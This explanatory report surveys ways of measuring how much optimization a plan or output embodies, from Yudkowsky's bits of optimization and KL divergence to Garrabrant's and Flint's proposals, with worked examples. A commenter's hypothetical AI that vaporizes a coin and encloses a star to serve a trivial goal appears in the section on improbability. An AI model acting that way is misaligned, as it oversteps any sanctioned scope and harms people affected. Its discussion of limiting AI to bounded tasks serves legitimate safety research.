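# Measuring how much optimization a plan or output embodies

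## The question and the terms it needs

In discussions of AI risk, optimization means narrowing many possibilities down to those that rank high by some standard. A chess program does this when it picks one move out of thirty, and natural selection does it when better-adapted animals leave more offspring. Researchers have tried to find a number for how much optimization a given plan, design or machine contains. They disagree about whether a finished thing has such a number and what a high one would mean for safety.

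The disagreement matters to people who want to use powerful AI only for limited tasks. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, describes one way to do this in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. Several AI systems propose competing plans, people choose among them with advice from other systems, and specialized systems then carry out the pieces, each with a bounded task and budget. Drexler cites large human institutions as a precedent, since they can send a spacecraft to the Moon although nobody in them understands the whole project. No system needs an open-ended goal of its own, but whoever combines the systems' work may still end up with something decisive, such as a weapon that other countries cannot counter.

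Nobody has settled whether the danger would come from the search that found the plan or from what the plan does when somebody follows it. If it comes from the search, a developer could make the system safer by weakening the search, and would want a measure of its strength. If it comes from what the plan does, the same plan would be just as dangerous had it been generated at random.

### Why a plan is awkward to measure

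In this report, a plan is a written course of action. It does nothing until someone or something carries it out, so until then it has no behavior to observe, whereas one can watch a thermostat correct a room's temperature. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, instead uses the word for the sequence of actions itself.

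Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe, discussed this in a September 2021 dialogue. Ngo asked about a system that never acts on its plans and only writes them down for people to read. Nate Soares, the moderator, noted that such a system outputs descriptions of plans that would work, while the agent people fear carries out its plans directly. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a difference, but replied that one extra line of code would turn the system into the agent.

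A plan is also the result of some selection process, which its text seldom shows. The instruction "take the northern road" reads the same whether a computer compared a million routes or a driver wrote down the first one that came to mind.

All of a plan's effects pass through its executor, and executors differ in how much they add. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky gives the example of a system that designs tiny machines and hands over DNA sequences for a laboratory to build. In his view, a person who reads the sequences and retypes them into an email makes the system no safer than a direct cable to the laboratory would. A person who understands each step and can refuse any of them adds a further stage of selection. The same plan can therefore lead to different results with different executors, and a number computed from the plan alone will not reflect that difference.

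### The basic terms

Suppose a mountain clinic needs a shipment of medicine. The plan has five steps: choose a supplier, a carrier, a route, a way to keep the cargo cold, and a departure time. Each step has four options, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 possible plans.

An *output* is whatever a system delivers, such as a plan, design, proof, program or answer. Here the output can be very short, because two binary digits can identify one option out of four, and a plan made of five such choices needs only 5 × 2 = 10 digits.

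An *outcome* is the state of the world after someone carries out the plan or uses the output. Different plans can lead to the same outcome. If only three of the five choices affected what happened, the 1,024 plans would lead to at most 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 different outcomes, with at least 16 plans leading to each.

The *process* is whatever produced the output, such as a search, a training run, a committee or a guess. One process might compare all 1,024 plans and return the best. Another might pick a plan at random, which would be the same plan with probability 1/1,024. A reader couldn't tell from the plan's text which process produced it.

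A *preference ordering* ranks plans or outcomes from worse to better, without specifying how much better one is than another. For the clinic, let the ordering follow how much usable medicine arrives, with cost breaking ties, so that the plans run from rank 1 (best) to rank 1,024. The plan at rank 4 has three plans above it, which could be slightly or vastly better.

Ranking the outcomes is enough to compare plans when everyone knows what each plan will lead to, but not when plans are gambles. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) showed this with five outcomes, ranked A to E from worst to best. The first gamble gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the second gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. If the outcomes are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles have an expected value of 2.4. If E is worth 5 instead, the second gamble is worth 3.0 and is the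 better choice. If E is worth 3.5, the second gamble is worth 2.1 and the first is better. The ranking of the outcomes is the same in all three cases. A utility function settles such cases by assigning a number to each outcome.

The *baseline* is the probability distribution that represents no optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes it as a person's beliefs about what would happen if that person did nothing or took some default action. In the clinic example, the simplest baseline gives each plan a probability of 1/1,024.

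*Bits of optimization* combine the ordering with the baseline. If p is the baseline probability of doing at least this well, the score is log₂(1/p), the number of times you double 1 to reach 1/p. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes, which has p = 2/8 and so scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The clinic's scores are as follows.

| Rank of the plan | Baseline probability of doing at least this well | Bits |
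|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| 2 | 1/512 | 9 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 8 |
| 32 | 1/32 | 5 |
| 512 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The single best plan scores 10 bits, and any plan among the best four scores at least 8. Each extra bit halves the share of plans that do as well. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, since one chance in a million is about 20 bits and one in a trillion is about 40. It also turns multiplication into addition. Each of the five steps has four options, which adds 2 bits, for a total of 10. A plan with twenty such steps would be one of about 1.1 trillion, and the best would score 40 bits.

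A low score is weak evidence that something searched for the plan. Blind picks among the clinic plans score about 1.4 bits on average, and half score 1 bit or more. A score of 10 bits is stronger evidence of search, although a blind pick will score that high about once in a thousand tries.

The choice of baseline can matter more than anything about the plan. A dispatcher who knows the region might rule out two of the four options at every step as obviously bad. That leaves 2⁵ = 32 plans, and if the best plan is among them, it now scores log₂ 32 = 5 bits, even though the plan itself hasn't changed. Yudkowsky, who introduced the measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), made a similar remark about solutions that seem obvious to people but would be very hard for a chimpanzee to find. People give such solutions a high probability from the start, so finding one doesn't impress them much.

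### Measuring the process: KL divergence

A score in bits describes a single plan. For a process that might produce any of several plans, the usual measure is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares the process's whole probability distribution with the baseline's. If Q is a plan's probability under the baseline and P is its probability under the new process, the KL divergence is the average of log₂(P/Q) over all plans, weighted by P. *Explanations for KL divergence* (2026) lists several ways to understand this quantity. One is expected surprise, meaning the average extra surprise of someone who expected the baseline but got the new process.

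A process that picks with equal probability among the best four clinic plans raises the probability of each from a baseline of 1/1,024 to 1/4. The ratio of the new probability to the baseline is 256, so the divergence is log₂ 256 = 8 bits. A process that always picks the best plan has a ratio of 1,024 and a divergence of 10 bits.

The two measures can disagree completely. A process that always produces the *worst* plan also has a divergence of 10 bits from the baseline, although the plan itself scores 0. The divergence measures how far the process has moved from the baseline but not whether its plans are better or worse, because the formula doesn't use the preference ordering.

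The two measures also differ when a process is only partly selective. Suppose a planner returns the best plan half the time and otherwise picks at random. Its divergence is about 4 bits, but the best plan still scores 10 bits whenever the planner returns it. Limiting the process to 4 bits therefore doesn't limit every plan a user receives to 4 bits.

KL divergence also lacks some properties of an ordinary distance, as *Explanations for KL divergence* notes. It is not symmetric, and it can grow without bound. The divergence is 8 bits going from the baseline to the best four plans, but it is infinite in the opposite direction because the baseline gives some probability to 1,020 plans that the selective process never produces.

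Developers of language models already use this quantity. Many of them fine-tune a model by reinforcement learning, which means adjusting it to earn more reward, and limit the KL divergence between the new model and an earlier one to keep the two similar. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) calls the earlier model the base policy, a policy being a rule for choosing what to do. This baseline is a working system whose behavior people know, unlike the evenly spread probabilities in the clinic example. The paper describes the method's appeal as a trade in which the developer gives up the very best behavior in the hope of avoiding catastrophic behavior.

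### Quality, difficulty and harm

People who ask how optimized a plan is may mean how good it is, how hard it was to find, or how much harm it could do.

Quality is the plan's place in the preference ordering. Bits of optimization measure that place relative to a baseline, and for the clinic, anyone who knows the number of bits can work out the plan's rank.

Difficulty is the work it took to find the plan, and it depends on who searched and how the problem is structured. If the five choices do not affect one another and the planner can judge every option separately, the planner can find the best plan with 20 judgments, by comparing 4 options at each of 5 steps. But if the choices work like a combination lock, where one full combination succeeds and a near miss reveals nothing, a planner who tries plans one after another will need about 512 attempts on average. The best plan scores 10 bits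 in both cases, and it would score the same if the planner had copied it from last year's files without searching.

Readers of the original proposals noticed that optimization power differs from effort. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* reported having confused the two for years, and described power as what an observer sees of a mind's effect on the world, and effort as dependent on the particular search and the resources each round uses. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but their scores in bits differ enormously. Yudkowsky himself had warned against equating optimization power with how impressive a solution looks to people. Deep Blue's programmers did their work on the chess computer once, while the machine had to search afresh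 in every game.

Harm is damage to things people care about, including things that the preference ordering leaves out. In the clinic example, suppose one of the four carriers is the region's only ambulance. It appears in 256 of the 1,024 plans, so a blind pick takes the ambulance off duty one time in four. If the ambulance is by far the fastest carrier, all of the best four plans may use it, in which case choosing among them makes the harm certain. If it is the slowest, those four plans might not use it at all, and the same 8 bits of selection would remove the harm. Poorly ranked plans can also be harmful. The plan at rank 1,024 scores zero bits, and it might both tie up the ambulance and spoil the medicine.

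To cause harm, a plan also needs someone or something able to carry it out. That depends on the world around the plan, so neither the plan's rank nor its KL divergence measures it.

Researchers disagree about how these quantities relate. In Yudkowsky's 2008 account, the more improbable a result is under the baseline, the more optimized it is. Others use "optimization" only for physical systems that keep moving toward a target despite disturbances, so by their definition a sheet of paper has no optimization of its own. Still others think a finished object can carry a measurable record of the work that produced it.

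MIRI holds that most plans that would reach a sufficiently hard goal are dangerous, whoever finds them, and the researcher John Wentworth takes a similar line in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022). Some theorists try to prove that a process that stays close to a harmless baseline can do only limited harm. One objection is that equal amounts of selection can do very unequal damage. Another view is that danger depends more on what the optimization is aimed at than on how much of it there is. A further worry, for anyone who splits a large project into small tasks, is that many modest selections can add up to one large one.

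## The view that a result is as optimized as it is improbable

Yudkowsky's 2008 measure rates a result by how unlikely one at least as good would have been without optimization. Because the clinic's 1,024 plans were equally likely, that probability was the share of plans ranked at least as high as the chosen one.

With an uneven baseline, one adds up probabilities instead. Suppose that, if nobody plans carefully, a shipment of medicine can end in four ways.

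| Outcome | Baseline probability | Probability of doing at least this well | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All doses usable | 1/16 | 1/16 | 4 |
| Most doses usable | 3/16 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Half the doses usable | 4/16 | 1/2 | 1 |
| No doses usable | 8/16 | 1 | 0 |

The score of an outcome x is log₂(1/S), where S is the total baseline probability of all outcomes at least as good as x. For example, "most doses usable" has a probability of 3/16 and the only better outcome has a probability of 1/16, so S is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits.

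The sum includes the better outcomes because an exact result can be improbable without being optimized. Any particular sequence of thirty fair coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion. For someone who wants heads, thirty heads score 30 bits, while a sequence with fifteen heads scores only about 0.8, because thirty fair flips produce at least fifteen heads 57% of the time.

A goal that would often be met anyway can never produce a high score. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only aim is that a certain coin not land heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then surrounds a star with solar collectors to power an endless check that the coin is gone. It scores only about 1 bit, because the coin already had an even chance of not landing heads. The score measures how improbable the AI's goal was and omits everything else the AI did to the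 universe.

### From outcomes to plans and devices

Yudkowsky extends the measure to plans. This requires knowing a plan's probable consequences, or measuring them repeatedly, and having a utility function rather than only a ranking of outcomes. We can then ask how improbably high the plan's expected utility is, relative to a baseline over all possible plans.

Suppose the weather is uncertain, and one of the clinic's plans delivers 900 usable doses on average. If only 8 of the 1,024 plans have an average that high, the plan scores log₂(1,024/8) = 7 bits. If a storm then ruins the shipment, the outcome scores 0 bits, but the plan still scores 7 bits. A careless plan ranked 900th scores about 0.2 bits, even if every dose happens to arrive intact.

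On this view, a plan can have a degree of optimization before anyone acts on it. But that degree depends on a forecast of what would result if a particular person carried it out, so it could be lower for a driver who would ignore the plan's cooling instructions.

By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky calls a Toyota Corolla an optimized physical object. People value the car mainly as a means to other things, so its score depends on how improbably useful it is for those purposes. Measuring that improbability requires a baseline set of objects, which the essay doesn't specify. One candidate is all the ways of putting together the same steel, glass and rubber, very few of which could transport anyone. (Functional information, a measure of how rare working objects are among possible ones, uses the same arithmetic.) The score also depends on the purpose. For a buyer who wants only a ton of scrap, every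 arrangement of the materials is equally good, so the Corolla scores zero.

### What the number is evidence of

Yudkowsky describes the score as a measure of how much the result would surprise an observer if no optimizer were present. He concludes that highly optimized results are strong evidence for optimizers.

That inference requires some way of knowing what the supposed optimizer wanted. A random-looking string of thirty coin flips might be exactly the string somebody was after. Yudkowsky answers that a claim about goals is justified only if it makes the observations shorter to describe. Naming one arbitrary string of thirty flips as the goal takes 30 bits, as many as listing the flips. "It wants heads" is short and would predict thousands of further flips. A reply to *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* similarly notes that any behavior can be described as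 perfect pursuit of exactly that behavior, and that the natural remedy is to allow only simple goals.

An explanation that appeals to goals also has to be better than simpler explanations. Yudkowsky notes that if a coin always comes up heads, "it always comes up heads" explains the flips without assuming that the coin wants anything. Goals become useful when an observer can't predict the steps but can predict where they lead. In another of his examples, which *Meaning and Agency* (2023) quotes, a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the next turn, but he is confident that they will reach the airport.

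A commenter tested this view with the principle of least action, the rule in physics that moving bodies follow paths that roughly minimize a quantity called the action. The commenter could not predict the path of several bodies pulling on one another, and the real path always had a smaller action than the commenter's best guess, so the principle seemed infinitely intelligent. By Yudkowsky's rule, the principle need not count as an optimizer, since the equations of motion already describe the path. Alex Altair, a researcher who has tried to make the measure more rigorous, accepts more cases. Altair considers a ball rolling into a basin to be weak optimization, and treats agents as a narrower class.

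Another commenter pointed out that the measure isn't enough to infer an optimizer. It uses the probability of doing *at least* this well without an optimizer, but Bayesian reasoning needs the ratio between the probability of the actual result with an optimizer and its probability without one. Suppose that any optimizer in the situation would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

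Even a large ratio can also leave it uncertain whether anyone competent worked on the plan. Suppose a competent planner would choose evenly among the clinic's best four plans, and someone finds the plan at rank 4. The planner would produce it with probability 1/4 and a blind pick with probability 1/1,024, so the ratio is 256, or 8 bits. If the finder initially gave competent involvement a one in a thousand chance, the odds become 256 to 999, or a probability of about 20%.

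One way to repair the inference is to treat the chosen plan as the best of N random draws from the baseline and ask what N would explain it. If the plan beats a fraction u of random draws, the likelihood of getting it from N tries is N × uᴺ⁻¹. The table is for a plan that only one random draw in 1,024 would beat.

| Number of tries (N) | Likelihood of this result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 91 |
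| 1,024 | 377 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 |

The likelihood peaks near 1,024 tries, and log₂ 1,024 = 10, so the best estimate agrees with Yudkowsky's 10 bits. The calculation also shows which other numbers of tries are plausible. This plan is less likely to be the best of ten thousand tries than the result of a single try, because ten thousand tries would almost always have produced a better one. A mediocre result can therefore be evidence against a strong optimizer, which answers the commenter's objection. The method relies on a baseline as much as the original measure does.

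### The choice of baseline

A commenter compared two tasks in which a program must output ten million binary digits. In the first, no two adjacent digits can be the same. In the second, the digits must form an audio file of a pleasant song. Only two strings solve the first task, one starting with 0 and the other with 1, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings encode pleasant songs, so success at the second task scores lower. Yet the second task is much harder, since a few lines of code can solve the first.

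Yudkowsky replied that producing the alternating digits looks easy because a person sees the short program at once and does the inventive work without noticing. Someone who could only submit random strings and learn whether they passed would find it harder than the other task. In effect, the two sides are using different baselines. The alternating string is extremely rare if all strings are equally likely. But if short programs are more likely than long ones, a program of 200 binary digits has a baseline probability of very roughly 1 in 2²⁰⁰, and its output scores about 200 bits at most.

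*Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020) uses a baseline of the second kind. It measures a whole AI model by finding the quantilizer that matches its performance. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the baseline. A model that does as well as a random pick from the top 1/1,024 has log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of optimization. The paper suggests a universal prior as the baseline, which gives simple policies more weight than complex ones, so goals that need more complex policies take more optimization. A reader pointed out that a program containing a description of its goal gets longer as the goal gets more complicated, even if it searches no better. Comparisons between goals therefore need a correction for the length of the goal's description.

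A related difficulty is that the score depends on the size of the search space. Suppose someone is looking for a short program that reproduces the human genome, and all candidate programs are equally likely. Allowing programs of up to 10 gigabytes instead of 1 gigabyte adds about 72 billion bits to the score of the same answer, but a critic of the measure said the larger limit probably makes the search no harder. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact scores for most real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal to compare practical methods with.

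#### Who is looking

The baseline depends on the observer, as Yudkowsky shows by contrasting Deep Blue with its programmers. Suppose that only one of 30 legal moves is good enough at each turn. A game of 40 such moves then represents about 196 bits of optimization, and a hundred games represent about 19,600. But according to Yudkowsky, a person who sees how the program works rates all the solutions together no higher than the feat of writing the program.

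A commenter found the same problem with a machine that solves a small puzzle. The puzzle has eight equally likely positions and the machine always reaches the best one, which scores 3 bits. If the machine runs again on a freshly scrambled puzzle, the total rises to 6 bits, though the machine is no better than before. The commenter proposed keeping the sum as a record of the optimization the machine has exerted, and defining the machine's *power* as its expected score per run. The problem hardly arises for a single plan, but it does for a reusable design.

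A deeper objection is that if the score is a kind of surprise, it should fall as the observer learns more about the system. Garrett Baker raised this in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. By this reasoning, an optimization algorithm stops being one if its author knows where it will end up, and nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything.

Altair replied that the measure asks how surprised one would be assuming there is no optimizer. An observer who knows there is one can still make that assumption. Their knowledge makes the result less surprising to them, but it does not make the system less of an optimizer. Baker was unconvinced, and compared the idea to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair answered that a measure is different from a definition. Length measures how much of an object there is, but an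 object is not defined as a thing with length. For Altair, optimization happens when a system's state moves up an ordering, and the bits only measure how far it moves.

An example of a tidying robot supports Altair's side. Suppose an observer gives an untidy room a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies the room, the result counts as 11 bits of optimization, even if the observer knew the robot would succeed, because the measure depends only on what would have happened without the robot. The observer can check that by experiment, setting up the same mess twice and leaving the robot out once.

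The experiment works because its baseline, a room without a robot, is well defined, but it is harder to say what a plan would look like without any planning. If the baseline is random letters and spaces, any readable page of instructions scores thousands of bits, whether or not the instructions are good. If the baseline is whatever an experienced dispatcher might jot down, the same page may score almost zero. Another commenter on the same essay argued that finding the right default distribution is basically the whole problem, since it means working out what makes some things harder to achieve than others. For example, getting a taco takes little effort in Berkeley but a great deal in the desert.

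Excluding the optimizer's influence can be awkward even when everyone knows where the optimizer is. In the airport example, the passenger is nearly certain of a timely arrival because the friend is competent. To get a useful baseline, the passenger has to forget the friend's competence and keep every other belief. *Meaning and Agency* argues that any general procedure for this would need a way to detect agents, so that it could identify what to forget. The measure would then help to check a suspected agent but not to find one. A commenter thought people did this easily, for instance by imagining a typical person in a capable friend's place. According to the reply, this often works in practice, but a satisfying general formula probably doesn't exist.

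*Meaning and Agency* instead compares the other party with the observer, which removes the need for an imaginary baseline world without an optimizer. An observer *endorses* someone's beliefs about an event if, on learning that this person gives the event probability p, the observer would also give it p. If Bob has seen how a coin landed and Alice has not, Alice endorses Bob's beliefs about it. This comparison does not give a number of bits. The commenter also objected that children are plainly agents, although adults do most things better.

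Other optimizers can distort the baseline too. Replies to *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* discuss a game in which a player could have let Shin, a much stronger player, take their place. If Shin would otherwise have stepped in and won 99% of the time, a win by the weaker player scores about 0.01 bits, however well they played. One reply accepts this score on the grounds that someone who cared only about their side winning should have let Shin play, and that choosing to play anyway makes more sense if the player had another goal, such as winning by themselves or having fun.

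### Counting how much better a result is

Yudkowsky's formula uses only the ranking of outcomes. The second-best of three equally likely outcomes always scores log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits, whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure that would reflect this difference.

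They later gave an example of how badly a score based only on the order of outcomes can mislead. Three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, so the default has an expected utility of 2.33. One action guarantees the outcome worth 3 and scores 0.58 bits. Another flips a coin between the outcomes worth 0 and 4. It scores 0 bits half the time and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits the other half, for an average of 0.79. The coin flip gets the higher score although its expected utility is only 2, which is worse than doing nothing. The default averages 0.72 bits, so the scores rank the three options in exactly the reverse order of their expected utilities.

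MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's first repair measured every utility from the worst possible outcome. The score depends on what share of the default's expected utility above that minimum comes from outcomes at least as good as the result. In the example, the outcome worth 4 supplies 4/7 of the total and scores log₂(7/4) = 0.81 bits. Adding an imaginary outcome with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero raises that score to 1.58 bits, although nothing that can happen has changed. They expected such additions to push scores toward zero, but in this example the score moves toward Yudkowsky's original value. A measure that depends so heavily on an impossible event isn't much use, and they abandoned it.

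#### Utility as description length

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, had already found an exact link between utilities and bits. His argument starts from codes such as Morse, which keeps messages short on average by using a single dot for the common letter *e* and four symbols for the rare *q*. An ideal code uses log₂(1/P) bits for something with probability P.

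Wentworth proposes choosing a code that suits the world somebody wants instead of the world as it is. A builder's code would give short descriptions to worlds with a finished house and long ones to worlds with piles of lumber. Building the house then shortens the world's description.

Any utility function over a finite set of outcomes yields such a code. Each outcome gets a target probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. For utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the weights are 1, 8 and 16, so the target probabilities are 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25, and the code lengths are 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit, so the action with the highest expected utility also has the shortest expected description. The guaranteed 3 takes 1.64 bits and the coin flip between 0 and 4 averages 2.64, so this method ranks them correctly.

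The expected length is the sum of the result's entropy, which measures how unpredictable it is, and the KL divergence of the actual distribution from the target. The guaranteed 3 has no entropy and a divergence of 1.64 bits. The coin flip has the same divergence, plus 1 bit of entropy. Wentworth describes maximizing expected utility as making the world more predictable and more like a particular model of it.

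*Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out a flaw in using the equivalence to measure optimization. Multiplying all utilities by ten leaves every choice between gambles unchanged, so it describes the same preferences, but moving from the worst outcome to the best now saves 40 bits instead of 4. The preferences don't determine the scale, so a number of bits means little until someone chooses one. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* itself notes that each utility function matches a whole family of models, one for every choice of scale.

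One reader asked about utilities with no upper limit, such as a count of paperclips, which have no best outcome to correspond to a code's shortest description. Wentworth answered that one can still count how many more or fewer bits each outcome needs relative to a reference point, even when the probabilities no longer add up to one. Another reader objected to the slogan that optimizing means compressing. Suppose a world takes 100 bits to describe, and someone hates a random quarter of its possible states and likes the rest. Getting into a liked state narrows the possibilities only from 100 bits to 99.58. Yudkowsky's measure also gives less than half a bit for this, even if every hated state is a catastrophe.

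#### The conditions and the impossibility result

In August 2023 MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel set down what a good measure should do. It compares the default distribution over outcomes with the distribution an action produces, given a utility function. They asked for the following:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
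- Adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility than another gets a higher score.
- An action that mixes two others gets the matching average of their scores.
- The measure is "interesting and not weird".

The last condition is informal. "Interesting" means the measure should offer insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility directly. "Not weird" rules out, for example, sensitivity to impossible outcomes.

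They proved that any measure that meets the first six conditions equals the expected utility of the action minus that of the default, divided by some unit. The averaging condition requires each outcome to have its own score and an action's score to be the average of its outcomes' scores. The fifth condition requires these averages to rank actions as expected utility does. A standard theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern then implies that the scores can differ from the utilities only in their zero point and unit, and the fourth condition fixes the zero point at the default.

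In the example, the unit could be the gap between the worst and best outcomes. The guaranteed 3 then scores (3 − 2.33)/4 = 0.17 and the coin flip scores −0.08. These numbers are sensible, but they add no information beyond the expected utilities. The theorem does not rule out a cleverly chosen unit that would make the measure interesting. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel therefore called their result moderately strong evidence that no measure can satisfy all seven conditions.

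Each earlier proposal violates at least one of the formal conditions. Yudkowsky's satisfies the two on rescaling utilities and the one on averages, but fails the other three. For example, its score can jump. If the worst outcome's utility in the example rises gradually from 0 to 3, the guaranteed 3 scores 0.58 bits until the two tie, then drops to zero. Altair's measure in *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012) divides the rate of change of expected utility by the current size of expected utility. In the example, going from 2.33 to 3 is a gain of 29%. Adding 100 to every utility changes no preference, but it reduces the gain to 0.7%.

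#### Garrabrant's proposal

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested giving up the condition on averages. He starts with a measure of disturbance, which is how far an action moves the world from its default, for better or worse. The amount of optimization is the least disturbance that could have produced a result at least as good as the actual one. An action that greatly disturbs the world for a small gain therefore gets the same score as the least disruptive way of achieving that gain.

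MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure the disturbance by KL divergence. To score the guaranteed 3, they find the distribution closest to the default among those with an expected utility of at least 3. It gives the three outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, for an expected utility of 0/6 + 3/3 + 4/2 = 3. Its divergence from the default, 0.14 bits, is the score. When an action lowers expected utility, its score is minus the smallest divergence needed to get back to the default's expected utility. The coin flip scores −0.02 bits.

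| Option | Expected utility | Average bits (Yudkowsky) | Expected description length (Wentworth) | Bits (Garrabrant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed 3 | 3.00 | 0.58 | 1.64 | 0.14 |
| Default | 2.33 | 0.72 | 2.31 | 0 |
| Coin flip between 0 and 4 | 2.00 | 0.79 | 2.64 | −0.02 |

Garrabrant's measure satisfies the other five formal conditions, but it can no longer be calculated by scoring each outcome and averaging the scores. An even mixture of the default and the guaranteed 3 scores 0.03 bits, whereas the average of their separate scores is 0.07. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare this to having a notion of entropy without a notion of information. Oddly, the formula also gives infinitely many bits to an action that guarantees the best outcome, because that action rules out outcomes that are possible under the default.

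The loss may be tolerable for plans, because a plan and its executor together produce a distribution over outcomes, which Garrabrant's measure can score. The measure has no separate score for the actual outcome. One still has to supply a default and a utility function, and people would argue about both for most real plans.

### Formal work since 2023

Altair argues against requiring utilities. In this view, an agent needs them to choose between gambles, but optimization is only movement up an ordering and can be studied in systems that involve no chance. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024), from the research program AI Safety Camp, tests that position and finds problems even without chance. If a system runs forever, someone has to choose when to evaluate it. Averaging its ranks over time is meaningless without numerical values, so one can only use something like its best,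 worst or median moment, and each choice favors a different system.

When outcomes depend on chance, the problem that a ranking alone cannot compare gambles returns. For example, one agent might reach the best of four states half the time and the third-best otherwise, while another reaches the second-best 99% of the time and the worst 1% of the time.

Converting ranks into bits does produce an answer, but the answer depends on the baseline. If the four states are equally likely by default, the first agent averages 1.21 bits and the second 0.99. If the default probabilities, from best state to worst, are instead 40%, 5%, 45% and 10%, the first agent averages 0.74 bits and the second 1.14, though nobody's preferences have changed. The baseline is serving as a utility function, even though nobody has asked how much better one state is than another. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame*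 observes that adding up such scores over time amounts to ordinary reward maximization, and doubts that the ordering is very useful by itself.

Other recent work measures systems instead of results. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) uses causal models, which represent how some variables influence others, to frame the question of how far a system can be seen as optimizing a goal. The closest earlier work it cites, by Orseau and colleagues in 2018, uses a system's behavior to calculate the probability that the system is an agent and not "just a device". That method assumes that an agent usually takes its best action and sometimes a random one, and it gives simple goals more weight. A discussion of *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* covers the idea of measuring, without a fixed goal, how readily a system achieves things that help with almost any goal, such as acquiring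 resources.

These methods require observations of behavior, preferably in many situations. A written plan may be the only available sample of the process behind it, and it doesn't show what that process would have produced if the roads had been closed or the clinic had asked for something else.

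## The view that only self-correcting systems optimize

In 2018 the AI researcher Daniel Filan used a bottle cap to argue against the idea that a thing optimizes whatever would go worse without it. Without the cap, the water would evaporate, or spill when somebody knocked the bottle over, so by that standard the cap optimizes for the water staying inside. In Filan's view the cap is only a rigid object, and whoever designed it did the optimizing.

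Filan admitted that Yudkowsky could answer this counterexample, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" explains the cap more simply than any goal does. Filan then added a harder one, a person's liver. It is complicated, and the person could not earn money without it, but it seems wrong to say that the liver optimizes its owner's bank balance. Filan wanted a definition based on how a system works inside, so that people could check a program for optimization without running it.

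A finished plan does nothing by itself, although somebody may have searched hard for it and following it may make a good result far more likely. Some researchers conclude that the plan contains no optimization, because they consider optimization an activity. They disagree about whether that activity is correcting for disturbances or searching among options.

### Flint's definition

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, considers a whole physical system at once, with no prior division into an agent and the things it acts on. Flint calls it an optimizing system if it meets these conditions:

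- It can start from any configuration in a large set, the *basin of attraction*.
- From there it tends to move toward a much smaller set, the *target configuration set*.
- It keeps moving toward the same target set when something disturbs it on the way.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by searching for the x that minimizes (x² − 2)². It starts with a guess of 1, computes the slope 4x(x² − 2), and moves downhill by a thousandth of the slope. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004, and later guesses rise gradually to 1.41421356. If somebody overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next guess is 2.916, and the program still reaches the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result after such interference.

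The program's basin doesn't include every number, though Flint describes the program as recovering from any of them. A guess of −1 leads it to −1.41421356, the negative square root of 2. A guess of 0 stops it at once because the slope there is zero, and a guess of 100 makes it overshoot further with every step.

The printed answer has no basin at all. If somebody changes 1.414 to 1.474 on the printout, it stays 1.474.

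In another example, Flint imagines sealing a construction crew in a chamber with food, beds, building materials and a blueprint. If somebody removes a wall during the night, the crew rebuilds it the next day. Many arrangements of the materials therefore lead to the same house. But the crew cannot recover from a disturbance that kills them or destroys the materials.

The capped bottle doesn't qualify. The water starts inside and stays inside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a drop placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. A commenter on Filan's example imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with mechanical arms, which would stay on the bottle whatever people tried. That cap would be an optimizer, and it would differ from an ordinary cap in the range of circumstances in which it stays on.

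Flint declines to say whether the liver does the optimizing, and compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. A person earning money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimizing system, and the liver is a necessary part of it.

Optimizing systems differ from one another in degree:

- *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be.
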